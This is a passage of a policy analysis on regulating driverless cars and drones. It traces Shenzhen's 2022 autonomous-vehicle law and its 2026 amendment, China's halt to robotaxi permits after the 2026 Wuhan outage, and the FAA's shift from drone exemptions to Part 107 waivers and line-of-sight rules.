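Beijing issued permits for seven years before it passed a law. Shenzhen passed its law in June 2022, while trials there were still small, and then let companies run taxis that did not fit the law.

The trials began under administrative rules. The city set technical requirements for test roads in 2018, and by March 2021 companies could test on about 145 km of road in nine districts, according to Caixin's *Shenzhen May Allow Citywide Unmanned Driving Trials* (2022). The article reported a January 2022 national guideline from China's main planning agency and another ministry under which Shenzhen would open the whole city to driverless trials, but the law that followed was more cautious.

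### The law of 2022

The law took effect on 1 August 2022. It treats trial cars and registered cars separately, according to the official English text, the Shenzhen Justice Bureau's *Regulations of Shenzhen Special Economic Zone on the Administration of Intelligent Connected Vehicles* (2024).

To run a trial, a company applies to the city's departments, and if they approve, the traffic police issue temporary plates. The trial can be a road test or a "demonstration application", in which the cars carry people or goods. Cars for ordinary use need registration, and the police register only models in the national vehicle catalogue or Shenzhen's own catalogue. To list a model in the city's catalogue, the manufacturer submits documents for review and then has a recognised laboratory test the car. Shenzhen could therefore admit a model that national ministries had not yet listed. Experts quoted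 in China Daily's *Shenzhen gives green light to fully autonomous vehicles* (2022) compared this to giving driverless cars an identity card, but wanted more testing before wider use.

Article 34 required a driver in every Level 3 and Level 4 car. Under Article 35, this person had to sit in the driver's seat, watch the road and be ready to take over. Only Level 5 cars could run without a driver, and only in areas that the traffic police designated.

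Shenzhen's law defined Level 4 more cautiously than SAE International does, because it still required a driver to take over if the system asked for help in certain environments. Robotaxis are Level 4 cars, so the law's permission to run without a driver did not help the companies that most wanted it. Deng (2022) reported in *China's southern tech hub Shenzhen becomes first city on mainland to regulate* that the start-up DeepRoute.ai still needed a safety operator when it tested its cars in the city the day after the law took effect.

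### What changed in 2026

The standing committee of Shenzhen's legislature amended the law on 25 May 2026, effective 1 July. Trivium China's *Shenzhen clears the way for city-wide driverless taxis* (2026) calls this the law's first major revision. The table compares the 2022 text with the amended one, which the Shenzhen government's *Gazette* of 29 June 2026 printed in full.

| Feature | 2022 text | 2026 text |
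|---|---|---|
| Who decides | City departments approve trials; district governments write the rules for districts that open fully, with the city's approval | The same, but the city government can also write rules for opening the whole city |
| What is allowed, where and at what scale | Level 3 and 4 cars with a driver; Level 5 cars without one, in areas the police designate; trials on selected roads or throughout selected districts | Level 4 cars may also run without a driver, in areas the police designate; trials may cover the whole city |
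| What evidence comes first | Approval and temporary plates for trials; review and laboratory tests for the city's catalogue | The same, but officials should support batch testing of identical trial cars |
| Who answers for violations and harm | The driver, if there is one; otherwise the owner or manager of a Level 5 car | The driver of a Level 3 car, or of any car under manual control; the owner or manager when a Level 4 or 5 system is driving |
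| How firms report incidents and officials withdraw permission | A call to the police; data from the 90 seconds before a crash; suspension of trials left to separate rules | The same |

A Level 4 car must normally have manual controls, but the amended law exempts special types and uses. If the system fails or cannot handle the situation, the car must reduce the risk by itself, for example by parking away from traffic, slowing down or getting remote help.

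Most of the changes loosen the rules, though a few tighten them. Manufacturers and sellers must now advertise their cars' abilities truthfully. The amended law also bans using the cars to illegally trade in or disclose personal information. The fine for running a trial without approval is still 100,000 to 500,000 yuan (about $14,000 to $70,000), and the police still seize the car.

The amendment also kept the limit to police-designated areas but extended it to many more cars. In 2022 the limit applied to Level 5 cars, which nobody was running as taxis. It now covers every car without a driver, so the traffic police can restrict where a driverless taxi service operates.

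### One collision under both texts

Suppose a company owns a registered Level 4 taxi. The taxi is driving itself, with an employee in the driver's seat, when it turns across a cycle lane and hits a cyclist. The police find that the taxi was at fault.

| Question | 2022 text | 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| What must the employee do while the car drives itself? | Watch the road and be ready to take over | Use the system as the manual instructs; no express duty to watch the road |
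| Whom do the police penalise? | The employee | The taxi's owner or manager, without demerit points |
| Who owes the cyclist compensation? | The employee | The owner or manager |
| Who can recover the money if a defect caused the collision? | The employee, from the manufacturer or seller | The owner or manager, from the manufacturer or seller |

China Justice Observer's *Shenzhen Clarifies Responsibility for Autonomous Driving-related Traffic Accidents* (2022) also interpreted the earlier text as placing liability first on the driver of a Level 3 or 4 car, who could then claim against the manufacturer. An employee on a driver's wage would therefore have had to prove that a car company's software was defective.

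Even then, the employee would probably not have paid the whole sum, because registered cars must carry liability insurance and China's Civil Code makes employers liable for harm their employees cause at work. The amendment has a clearer effect on the penalty, because the employee no longer receives a fine and demerit points for a software error. It makes little difference to someone at the wheel of their own Level 4 car, who still has to pay as its owner.

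The amendment also closed a gap in the liability rules. The 2022 text covered cars with a driver and Level 5 cars without one, but not Level 4 cars without a driver, because it required Level 4 cars to have one. Once legislators dropped that requirement, they had to make someone other than a driver liable. They went further than necessary by making the owner or manager liable even when a person is sitting at the wheel.

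Liability for a Level 4 car now depends on whether the system was driving. If the employee grabs the wheel a second before the collision, the taxi is arguably under manual control and the employee is liable again. The law has no special rule for such a late handover.

Investigators would need the car's data to settle the matter. The car must record its position, driving mode and video from inside and outside for at least 90 seconds before an accident, and keep the recording for at least 30 days. The recording should show who was in control and what the employee could see. As in California, the requirement does not cover what the car does after the impact.

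These rules apply only to registered cars. Article 50, which the amendment left unchanged, excludes trial cars from the chapter on violations and accidents. An official of Shenzhen's intelligent-vehicle industry association told the Securities Times that driverless vehicles in the city were still limited to tests and demonstrations (*Driverless Cars Across All of Shenzhen on 1 July?*, 2026). The new liability rule therefore did not yet cover the driverless taxis that people in Shenzhen could hail.

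If the taxi in the example were a trial car, separate rules would apply. The Shenzhen transport bureau's draft *Implementing Rules for Road Tests and Demonstration Applications* (2025) would have the police decide fault and damages under ordinary traffic law. The company would need at least 5 million yuan (about $700,000) of accident cover for each car, so the cyclist would have a good chance of being paid under any of these rules.

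### Driverless taxis before the law allowed them

By early 2026 Pony.ai was running taxis with nobody at the wheel in Shenzhen's Nanshan district. The Wire China reported that a 20-minute ride could cost as little as 13 yuan ($1.86). In another district, the start-up WeRide ran a self-driving bus that still had a safety operator behind the wheel. Article 34 required a driver in Level 4 cars until the end of June 2026, so Pony.ai's taxis appear to have been illegal.

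The explanation is probably Article 19, in the chapter on trials. Its 2022 version left any matter that "this chapter" did not cover to the authorities' own trial rules. The chapter did not mention drivers, so officials could decide whether a trial car needed one. This reading is plausible but not certain, because Article 34 contained no exception for trial cars, whereas the chapter on violations and accidents expressly covered only registered cars.

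Four city departments issued trial rules on 20 October 2022, and these apparently already allowed some trials with an empty driver's seat. The transport bureau proposed a revision three years later. Its *Drafting Note on the Implementing Rules* (2025) presented a limit of 10 passenger cars in a company's first driverless batch as a relaxation, which implies that an earlier limit existed. A draft of the city's *Technical Guidance on Open Roads*, from December 2024 or earlier, also covered driverless trials.

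*Shenzhen unveils new regulations to support fully driverless vehicle testing* (Greg, 2025) summarises the revision, which gives the fullest account of the city's intended conditions. Cars would need 30,000 km of ordinary trials before a driverless test, and another 10,000 km of driverless tests before they could carry people or goods without a driver at the wheel. Companies could have up to 20 goods vehicles in a first batch but only 10 passenger cars, because the bureau wanted driverless trials to start with goods. Each vehicle would need a safety officer to monitor it and take over in an emergency, though not necessarily from the driver's seat.

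The draft also grades roads from 1 to 4 by complexity, and companies would have to progress from simpler roads to more complex ones. The departments could move a company back to simpler roads if it performed badly. They would have to end a vehicle's trial if the vehicle ran a red light or was at fault in a crash that killed or seriously injured someone. Shenzhen's law has no comparable rules, so officials control driverless taxis mostly through documents they can rewrite without a vote.

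Article 17 of the 2022 law let the city open whole districts to trials and explore commercial services there, under measures that each district government wrote and the city approved. Economic Daily's *Speeding Up the Rollout of Intelligent-Driving Cars* (2026) reports that Pony.ai received permits for fully driverless commercial service in Bao'an and then in Nanshan. The city also kept adding trial roads, and its sixth list added 43, all in Bao'an, with a total length of about 106 km.

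Pony.ai also announced a permit in 2025 that it described as city-wide, but this is hard to reconcile with the other evidence. The law at the time provided for opening selected districts, not the whole city. Economic Daily mentioned only the two district permits in July 2026, and the industry association said the city had not yet issued any policy on commercial pilots. The permit may have let Pony.ai apply for further areas without starting again, but it probably did not let the company charge for driverless rides throughout Shenzhen.

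### Did the permits reshape the law?

The order of events suggests that the early permits shaped the amendment. Driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers in two districts before legislators dropped the driver requirement. Other parts of the amendment also follow earlier administrative work. The draft trial rules of October 2025 would have let companies skip repeat tests on cars of the same model, architecture and system, and under the amended law officials are to support batch testing of cars that match in those three respects. In January 2026 Shenzhen and five nearby cities began recognising one another's trial approvals, and four months later the legislature told the city government to promote such cooperation.

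A change to Article 19 also fits this account. The 2022 text left to the national trial rules whatever "this chapter" did not cover, and the amended version leaves to them only what "this regulation" does not cover. Article 34 is part of the regulation, so it may now apply to trial cars as well. If legislators had changed Article 19 but kept the old driver requirement, they would have put the legality of Pony.ai's service in doubt.

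But permits in other cities may have influenced Shenzhen's law as much as Shenzhen's own permits did. In its drafting note, the transport bureau counted about 9,800 km of roads open to fully driverless cars across China in 2024, and more than 710 plates for such cars. It named Beijing, Guangzhou and Wuhan as places where the trend towards driverless cars was strong, and proposed borrowing from cities that had kept updating their rules. The bureau wrote the note to explain the draft trial rules, not the amendment, but it leads the city's work on driverless trials.

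Shenzhen's own action plan for 2022 to 2025 aimed to have more than 1,000 driverless vehicles on the roads by the end of 2025, according to the Qianhai Authority, which runs a business zone in the city. Officials could hardly reach that number with registered cars while each Level 4 car needed a driver.

Pony.ai had a strong financial interest in the amendment, but there is no direct evidence that it lobbied for it or influenced the text. The company told Economic Daily that its newest taxis in Shenzhen began to earn a monthly profit per vehicle in February 2026, with up to 25 orders per car on the best day. Putting a driver back in every car would probably have eliminated that profit.

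Writing the driver requirement into a statute did not lock it in, and it lasted less than four years. Companies had not built their business around the requirement, because the chapter on trials let them operate without a driver, and removing it saved them money. The case supports the prediction that early rules are easier to loosen than to tighten. Arizona and Shenzhen both ended up with a statute that allows cars without drivers, but Arizona's legislators wrote an existing policy into law, while Shenzhen's had to reverse their own earlier decision.

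### An amendment during a halt

Shenzhen's legislators loosened the law while China had halted new permits nationwide after the Wuhan outage. The amending decision gives no reasons. The closest thing to an official explanation is *Will Shenzhen Open the Whole City to Driverless Cars? An Official Response* (2026), from the national platform for refuting online rumours. It says the amendment was meant to follow the latest national requirements and keep up with fast-changing technology, but it does not identify those requirements or mention the outage or the halt.

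The platform was responding to claims that driverless taxis would run throughout Shenzhen from 1 July and put drivers out of work. It repeated the industry association's view that the phrase "orderly exploration" in Article 17 gives the city legal authority but sets no timetable. On this reading, the amendment did not conflict with the halt, because it widened what officials could approve later but issued no permits.

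The city's policy also favoured wider driverless operation before the outage. The national guideline of January 2022 already planned for trials across Shenzhen, and the draft trial rules of October 2025 supported cars with nobody inside. On 23 March 2026 the city's planning agency published a plan to speed up commercial operation and open roads by grade, as GMT8 Press reported in *Shenzhen* (2026). The amendment therefore seems to complete an existing policy.

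The amendment requires Level 4 cars to park out of the way or get remote help when something goes wrong. The 2022 law already had nearly the same requirement for Level 5 cars, and legislators extended it when they allowed Level 4 cars to run without drivers. The requirement could look like a response to the outage because it would be useful if many cars failed at once, but legislators did not set a minimum number of remote staff or a time limit for clearing a stopped car. Judging by the dates and official reasons, no part of the amendment counts as a response to an incident.

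### A different rule in the national draft

Shenzhen may not keep its new liability rule for long. In August 2026 China's national legislature began reviewing a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law with a chapter on autonomous vehicles. Under the draft, the manufacturer or importer is responsible when a car breaks a traffic rule while driving itself, according to Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles in draft road safety law* (2026) and Caixin's *China Aims to Clarify Liability for Autonomous Cars* (2026). Shenzhen instead penalises the owner or manager. The draft would therefore move the penalty in the cyclist example from the taxi company to the carmaker, though who compensates the cyclist is a separate question.

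National lawmakers had four years of experience with Shenzhen's law to draw on when they proposed a different rule. If they adopt the draft, Shenzhen will have to change its rule or use its special legislative powers to keep it.

The city may also have less use for its own product catalogue. In August 2026 the national industry ministry published China's first binding safety standards for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, which take effect on 1 July 2027, as Xiao and Ge (2026) reported in *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving*. Shenzhen created its catalogue before such standards existed. Its legislators kept the catalogue in 2026, but a manufacturer that must meet the national standards anyway will have less reason to seek a listing valid in only one city.

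## China's halt to new permits after the 2026 Wuhan outage

China had stopped issuing new permits for driverless cars when Shenzhen's legislators loosened their law in May 2026. The halt followed an outage in Wuhan, where Baidu's taxi service, Apollo Go, ran cars with nobody at the wheel across about 3,000 square kilometres, its largest such area.

### The evening of 31 March

At 20:57 on 31 March 2026, Apollo Go cars began stopping on Wuhan's main roads and elevated expressways, according to a police notice reported by TechNode (2026). Some stood in fast lanes with their hazard lights flashing. A traffic officer said at least 100 cars had stopped, Reuters reported.

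Police said that nobody was hurt and that passengers could open the doors, but some hesitated to get out into traffic. Some cars stood still on the Third Ring Expressway for more than 30 minutes, and other vehicles rear-ended stopped ones, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). Gioino (2026) reported in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* that the longest waits reached two hours.

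Passengers' accounts of the emergency service differ. According to Consumer Daily (2026), one passenger reached an agent within seconds of pressing the SOS button, heard that the network had failed, and left with the promise of a refund. According to the news site iFeng (2026), another said that the system kept cutting off the emergency calls and that it took more than 20 attempts to reach customer service.

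The cause is still not public. Police said their preliminary finding was a system malfunction, and on 2 April Wuhan's transport bureau promised to publish the results of an investigation. By early September Baidu had not disclosed the cause or its fix. Outside experts suspected that the cars had lost their communication links, while someone in the industry suggested that a safety self-check had stopped them. Both explanations could be true, since a car may be designed to stop when it loses contact with its control centre, but neither has been confirmed.

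Other companies had reason to say their cars would behave differently. Pony.ai's chief technology officer, Tiancheng Lou, told investors in May that its cars could drive normally without a network connection and would pull over safely if a component failed (*First Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call*, 2026).

### From a meeting to a halt

On 14 April, departments of the industry, public security and transport ministries met local officials. They told local authorities to inspect their own test programmes, correct any problems and strengthen supervision and emergency response. *Robotaxi Incident Prompts China to Recheck Smart Car Road Tests* (Wang and Woo, 2026) linked the order to the Wuhan outage. Internet Info Agency reported that the departments also promised a system for evaluating the technology's maturity and safety at national, local and company level. The government's account, gov.cn's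 *China Urges Orderly Road Testing of Intelligent Connected Vehicles* (2026), does not mention a halt to permits.

Bloomberg reported the halt on 29 April, in an article The Star republished as *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. Its sources were unnamed because they were not authorised to speak publicly, and the three ministries did not answer Bloomberg's questions. The table shows how much of the later story also depends on unnamed sources.

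| Event in 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 31 March: about 100 cars stop | Police notice and a traffic officer's statement |
| 1 April: Baidu suspends its Wuhan service | Baidu's customer service |
| 14 April: ministries order self-inspections | Government announcement |
| April: halt to new Level 4 permits | Unnamed sources; Caixin also described a regulatory pause in May |
| Late June: national safety review ends | Unnamed sources |
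| July: permits gradually resume | Unnamed sources; companies announced new permits in October |

The halt itself is fairly well established. When Bloomberg asked about it, Pony.ai said its services were running normally and WeRide said it supported the authorities' efforts. Neither company is reported to have denied the halt. Its exact terms are less certain, because only Bloomberg's sources described them.

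### What the halt covered

According to those sources, companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start new test projects or expand to new cities. The halt applied to Level 4 permits and left existing services running, except Baidu's in Wuhan.

Officials could also keep writing rules. Chongqing, a city in the southwest, issued its *Rules for Motorway Testing of Intelligent Connected Vehicles* (2026) on 6 May. Pingshan, a district of Shenzhen, introduced rules that month for paid pilot schemes with no one in the driver's seat, according to the online guide *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026). Its author compiled the guide with AI tools and tried to check it with experts in China.

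Fleets also kept growing, which seems to contradict the ban on adding cars. WeRide's fleet in China grew from about 800 cars in late March to about 1,000 at the end of April, and Pony.ai's grew by about 250 in two months to more than 1,700 by 24 May, according to Caixin's *China Robotaxi Firms Expand Fleets Despite Regulatory Pause* (2026).

Most of the 200 cars WeRide added could have entered service before the halt, because its count ended on 30 April, one day after Bloomberg's report. The increase cannot include cars abroad, because the figure of 1,000 covers only China. WeRide (2026) counted about 1,300 robotaxis worldwide.

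Pony.ai's growth is harder to explain this way, because its count runs almost four weeks past Bloomberg's report. Some of its new cars may have gone abroad, as the company had services in Croatia, Qatar, Singapore and South Korea and was starting driverless operation in Dubai. Cities had most likely approved the rest earlier. Chinese cities often approve cars in batches, and a company can take months to build a batch and put it into service. But the published totals do not show which cars already had permits, so some cities may instead have applied the halt loosely, or Pony.ai may have counted cars not yet in service.

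If earlier approvals explain the growth, a short halt hardly restricts a large operator until it runs out of approved cars, while a newcomer with no permit has to wait from the first day. Pony.ai's behaviour fits this. On 26 May, during the halt, it raised its year-end target from 3,000 cars to 3,500, and its executives did not mention the halt in their prepared remarks.

### Why ministries could stop city permits

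Cities issue the permits, but most do so under trial norms that three national ministries adopted in 2021. The Xiamen industry bureau's draft *Implementing Rules for Road Tests, Demonstration Applications and Demonstration Operations* (2026) cites those norms as its basis, as do Chongqing's motorway rules. In Xiamen, the industry bureau coordinates the programme, the traffic police issue temporary plates and handle accidents, and the transport bureau oversees commercial operation. The national departments that met on 14 April deal with the same three subjects, so they could directly reach the officials who issue permits.

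Local rules also rank below national ones, although Shenzhen has special powers to make some exceptions. Many other cities rely on administrative documents, which generally cannot create new licences or penalties. A city can therefore decide which roads to open and how many test miles to require, but its programme depends on the national government's continued consent.

The ministries have more direct control over which vehicle models are approved for ordinary production and sale. In November 2023 four ministries began a pilot for Level 3 and Level 4 models that were ready for mass production. The pilot required a safety operator in the driver's seat (Han Kun, a law firm, 2023), so companies could not use it to run taxis with nobody at the wheel. Two Level 3 models received conditional approval in 2025 (Cheng, 2026, *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles*). Robotaxi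 companies have instead depended on permits from cities.

Neither the government's account of the April meeting nor Bloomberg's report identifies a legal provision behind the halt. The ministries probably instructed city officials to stop approving applications. Regulators had also frozen approvals in late 2024, after Wuhan residents protested that robotaxis would take taxi drivers' jobs, and resumed them in early 2025, according to The Star. No city had to amend its rules on either occasion, and the ministries could begin and end each freeze quietly.

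China's response was broader than California's. California suspended only Cruise after the 2023 collision, and no company after the 2025 Waymo outage. China stopped every company from expanding, even in cities where nothing had failed, but let them keep the cars they already had on the road.

### Resumption, and Baidu's partial return

China began issuing permits again in some cities after the review ended in late June, according to *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze*, a Bloomberg report republished by The Star. One of the first went to Momenta, a self-driving company, for trials in Shenzhen. Firmer evidence that permits had resumed came in October, when the carmaker Xpeng announced a permit to carry paying passengers in Guangzhou, as China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026) reported.

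Baidu's cars began returning to Wuhan's streets in early July, some with safety drivers. By 3 August people could hail them in three districts, iFeng reported. Later that month, users in the city's economic development zone were completing trips, but users in Caidian district could order a ride and wait a long time without getting a car, according to Consumer Daily. The service avoided the busiest central areas. In early September, five months after the outage, the service was still only partly open.

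On 18 August Baidu also changed the risk notice that passengers accept when they order a ride. The notice now describes the technology as still being tested and lists network failures, hacking and power cuts among the known risks. Passengers who order a ride are taken to accept these risks voluntarily. At that point they had not yet received an explanation of the network failure in March.

### The national safety standard

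The industry ministry announced the mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems on 4 August. The standard covers passenger and goods vehicles but not automated parking, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Companies may not make, sell or import products that fail a mandatory standard.

Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) sets out the main requirements:

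- The manufacturer must manage safety from design through to use on the road, and test the system in simulation, on closed tracks and on public roads.
- The system must be at least as safe as a competent and attentive human driver. The standard also defines when and how a car must carry out a minimum risk manoeuvre, such as stopping safely.
- A Level 3 system must monitor whether the driver is ready to take over, and manufacturers must tell users what the system can and cannot do.
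- Assessors review the manufacturer's safety management and documents, and an outside organisation then tests the vehicle.

The last requirement combines something like California's safety case with outside tests like Beijing's.

The ministry had planned the standard before the Wuhan outage. A voluntary version dates from 2024, and the ministry published a draft of the mandatory one in February 2026, already with the effective date of 1 July 2027. *China drafts new safety standards for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reported this at the time and connected the draft to earlier accidents, some of them fatal. The first comment period closed on 13 April, two weeks after the outage, and a second ran from 17 to 24 June. Officials could therefore have changed details because of Wuhan, but the outage did not alter the standard's timetable.

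It is also unclear how well the standard would prevent a similar failure. Suppose a city has 500 robotaxis and each is stuck 0.1 per cent of the time, independently of the others. On average, half a car is stuck at any moment, and 100 would practically never be stuck at once. If all 500 also depend on one communication link that fails for an hour each year, they could all stop during that hour. Tests of individual cars are good at finding independent faults but can easily miss a shared one. The review of a manufacturer's safety management might catch it if assessors ask what happens when the whole fleet loses its connection.

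### Timing, supervision and structure

The outage clearly delayed new permits. Approvals stopped for roughly two to three months, and Baidu lost its Wuhan service for about four. The outage's effect on supervision is harder to measure. The self-inspections were a direct response, but the promised evaluation system was still only a proposal in September, when nine national agencies included work on assessing technical maturity and safety in their industry plan to 2030.

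Shanghai's new test rules, in force since 30 October, come closest to setting permit conditions for a failure like Wuhan's. If a driverless test car gets stuck, the company must send staff to it within 15 minutes. Each remote safety officer may normally watch only one car, or up to three with approval, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*. These conditions would have helped Wuhan's passengers, although the 15-minute limit would be hard to meet if a hundred cars stopped together. But Shanghai was replacing rules from 2021 anyway, and the dates alone are not enough to conclude that the outage led it to add these conditions.

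| Feature | Before the outage | By November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | City departments, under national norms | The same |
| What is allowed, where and at what scale | Areas and fleets that each city approves | The same, after a temporary halt to expansion |
| What evidence comes first | City tests and mileage requirements | The same; outside tests under the national standard from July 2027, planned before the outage |
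| Who answers for violations and harm | National traffic law and local rules | The same; a national draft would make manufacturers answer for violations |
| How firms report incidents and officials withdraw permission | Mostly local rules | Nationwide self-inspections; a rescue deadline in Shanghai |

The permit system kept its structure, in which cities approve companies in stages. This does not amount to lock-in, because nothing suggests that the ministries wanted to issue robotaxi permits themselves but found the change too difficult. They had less reason to take over permitting because they could already stop approvals in every city.

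The draft traffic law could change this more than the outage did. Its Article 101 would let national authorities order a manufacturer to suspend or recall an automated system that posed a road safety risk. As far as the public record shows, the ministries could halt new permits in April only through the cities. The new power would apply to cars already on the road, in every city at once.

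## US drones: first exemptions, the 2016 rule and a decade of waivers

In the United States, one national agency, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), decides who may fly a drone commercially and on what terms, whereas China's ministries had to work through city officials to halt permits for driverless cars. A drone company therefore cannot find looser rules by moving to another state, as Uber did when it left California for Arizona. The FAA began exempting companies from its aviation rules in 2014, wrote a general rule for small drones in 2016, and has made exceptions to that rule ever since.

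### Six film companies

In 2012 Congress gave the FAA until September 2015 to fit small drones into the national airspace. Cooley, the law firm that represented the first film companies to apply, said the agency was expected to miss the deadline and had begun granting exemptions case by case. It granted them under Section 333 of the 2012 act, which let the Secretary of Transportation decide that a drone was safe enough to fly without the airworthiness certificate that ordinary aircraft need. The Secretary had to consider the drone's size, weight and speed, how close it would fly to airports and populated areas, and whether it would stay within the operator's sight.

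The FAA granted the first six exemptions on 25 September 2014, all to companies that filmed from the air. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *U.S. Transportation Secretary Foxx Announces FAA Exemptions* (2014) gives the main conditions:

- The operator had to hold a private pilot's licence, the ordinary licence for flying light aircraft.
- The drone had to stay within the operator's line of sight at all times.
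- Flights had to stay within a restricted area on the film set.
- The company had to inspect the drone before each flight and could not fly at night.
- A separate FAA authorisation set flight rules and required prompt reports of accidents and incidents.

The drones also had to weigh less than 55 pounds (25 kg), and each flew with a team of three, according to Cooley (2014).

The companies had proposed the first three conditions. The FAA accepted them and added the inspection and the ban on night flights. Applicants thus wrote much of the first permit, as driverless car companies later did in California when they proposed where their cars would run. The drone companies also had to show that their flights would not reduce safety, or would be at least as safe as flights under the rules they sought exemption from. They submitted flight manuals, which the FAA called a key factor in its decision.

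### How one exemption justified the next

Next TV's *FAA OKs Exemptions for TV/Movie Drone Use* reported that the FAA's head, Michael Huerta, said at the time that the exemptions were for those six companies and not for film production as a class. But 40 other requests were already waiting, and the agency soon used the first grants to justify more. In a later exemption for filming and aerial data collection, the FAA told the applicant that it had already approved requests "similar in all material respects", citing its grants to Astraeus Aerial, one of the original six, and to two later applicants, Clayco and VDOS. The FAA used the same sentence and the same three cases in another grant.

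In April 2015 the FAA made this a standard procedure. It could issue a "summary grant", without repeating the safety analysis, if a request resembled one it had already approved. By the time the general rule took effect in August 2016, the agency had issued more than 5,000 exemptions. No statute required it to treat a surveyor like a film company, but reusing a finished analysis saved a great deal of work. Officials were starting from the text they already had, which is the first step in the sequence by which a permit could come to bind later regulation.

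The FAA still works this way. In 2018 Congress replaced Section 333 with Section 44807, which also covers flights beyond the operator's sight. Hylio, which makes crop-spraying drones, was the first company to receive one type of blanket authorisation under that section, and the FAA announced that Hylio's authorisation would be the "standard template" for all the others.

The FAA's supervision of drone operators did not keep up with its approvals. The agency had approved thousands of operators by the time *FAA Lacks a Risk-Based Oversight Process for Civil Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016), an audit by the DOT Office of Inspector General, found that it had no risk-based process for overseeing them.

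### What the 2016 rule kept

The general rule, Part 107 of the federal aviation regulations, took effect on 29 August 2016. A company that stayed within the rule's limits no longer needed an exemption.

| Condition | First exemptions (2014) | Part 107 (2016) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | Under 55 pounds | Under 55 pounds | Kept |
| Height | Up to 400 feet (about 120 m) | Up to 400 feet, or higher close to a structure | Kept, slightly loosened |
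| Line of sight | At all times, with a second person watching | At all times; second person optional | Kept, slightly loosened |
| Night | No flights | No flights, except at twilight with lights | Kept, slightly loosened |
| People nearby | Closed set | No flights over people who are not taking part, unless they are under cover | Rewritten for general use |
| Operator's qualification | Private pilot's licence | Minimum age of 16, a written test and a security check | Replaced |
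| Airworthiness certificate | Not required | Not required | Kept |
| Approval before flying | Individual petition with manuals | None, outside controlled airspace | Dropped |
| Reports | Accidents and incidents | Serious injuries, or more than $500 of damage to other property | Narrowed |

The new qualification mattered most to small businesses. A private pilot's licence takes at least 40 hours of flying and costs thousands of dollars, and much of the training has little to do with small drones. Companies that had already paid for licensed pilots had some reason to defend the licence requirement, because it kept out cheaper rivals. But the FAA dropped it less than two years after the first exemptions.

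Part 107 and the exemptions both drew on older ideas, so the similarities in the table don't show that the rule copied the exemptions. The FAA had advised model aircraft hobbyists to stay below 400 feet since 1981 and had been working on a rule for small drones since 2008. Section 333 mentioned line of sight. The exemptions probably gave the FAA confidence in these limits, but the limits would likely have been similar without them.

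### Waivers under Part 107

Under Part 107, an operator can ask the FAA for a waiver to fly at night, over people, beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), from a moving vehicle, in controlled airspace, or above the speed and height limits. A waiver can also let one pilot fly several drones at once. The FAA cannot waive the weight limit, the requirement for a pilot's certificate, or the line-of-sight rule for a company that delivers other people's goods for payment. Long-distance delivery companies have therefore needed exemptions and an air carrier certificate, the kind of approval that charter airlines hold. The FAA had certified seven drone operators this way by 2025, according to its *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026).

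To get a waiver, an applicant must convince the FAA that the flight "can safely be conducted" under the waiver's terms. For a BVLOS flight, this means explaining how the operator will detect other aircraft, keep track of the drone and respond if the radio link fails. The rule sets no standard for how well the operator must do any of this. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FAA had not clearly told operators how their requests could meet its requirements, or how it reviewed them. An applicant's best guide was often a waiver the FAA had already granted.

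Almost all of the earliest waivers were for night flights, and requests to fly beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) became more important later. In 2024 the FAA approved 809 Part 107 waivers, more than three times as many as the year before, and 203 of them were for BVLOS flights. These figures come from *FAA Data Confirms What the Drone Industry Already Knows*, an article in Inside Unmanned Systems by the head of AUVSI, the drone industry's trade association. The article estimated that the FAA approved 9 per cent of applications in 2023 and 19 per cent in 2024. AUVSI was campaigning for a general BVLOS rule, so it had a reason to stress the low rates. The rates also don't distinguish unsafe proposals from badly written ones.

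### Night flight and flight over people

The FAA proposed in February 2019 to allow routine flights at night and over people, and the final rule took effect in April 2021.

For night flights, the 2021 rule largely codified the waivers. The FAA had usually required waiver holders to fit a flashing light visible from three miles away and to learn how darkness can mislead the eye. The rule required the same kind of light and added night flying to the test and training for drone pilots. Once these conditions were routine, the agency had little reason to check them one application at a time.

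The FAA had granted few waivers for flight over people, however. The risk also depends on how badly a falling drone would hurt someone, which can't be learned from a record of successful flights. The rule therefore sorted drones into four categories. The first covers drones that weigh 0.55 pounds (250 g) or less and have no exposed parts that could cut skin. The next two limit the energy a heavier drone could transfer to a person it hits, with tighter restrictions on where drones in the more dangerous category can fly. Drones in the fourth need an airworthiness certificate. This approach drew more on injury research and an advisory committee's work in 2016 than on waivers.

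The 2021 rule loosened two of the original limits, and there is no sign that operators or officials had come to depend on them. It kept the line-of-sight requirement.

### Exceptions to the line-of-sight rule

The requirement has two purposes. A person who can see the drone can steer it away from people and buildings, and can look out for aircraft, which the drone must always avoid. Cameras and satellite positioning can do much of the first job, but the second is harder because a small aeroplane or helicopter may not broadcast its position.

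Many operators with BVLOS permission have therefore posted visual observers along the route to watch for approaching aircraft, since the pilot cannot see the drone. In March 2022, for example, FedEx and Memphis's airport authority received a waiver for BVLOS test flights with observers. Later that year FedEx gained permission to fly this way across the whole airport.

The FAA used two national programmes to learn from such flights. It ran the Integration Pilot Program from 2017 to 2020 and then started BEYOND, in which state, local and tribal governments work with drone companies. BEYOND aimed to move from waivers to general rules, but a June 2025 audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general found that participants' flights remained heavily supervised. *FAA Makes Significant BVLOS Progress, But Critical Gaps Remain* (McNabb, 2025) reports the audit's finding that, of more than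 44,000 BVLOS flights under BEYOND, operators flew fewer than 763, or about 2 per cent, without an observer. Two related partnership programmes recorded 85,753 flights, 94 per cent of them BVLOS and all with an observer.

These records have errors. According to Unmanned Airspace's *Inspector General says FAA could improve BVLOS programme goals and data*, one operator told the auditors that it had flown without observers, but the FAA's data showed that it had used them. The true share of flights without observers could therefore be higher than 2 per cent. However, several participants told the auditors that paying for observers made BVLOS flights uneconomic, which suggests that using observers was common.

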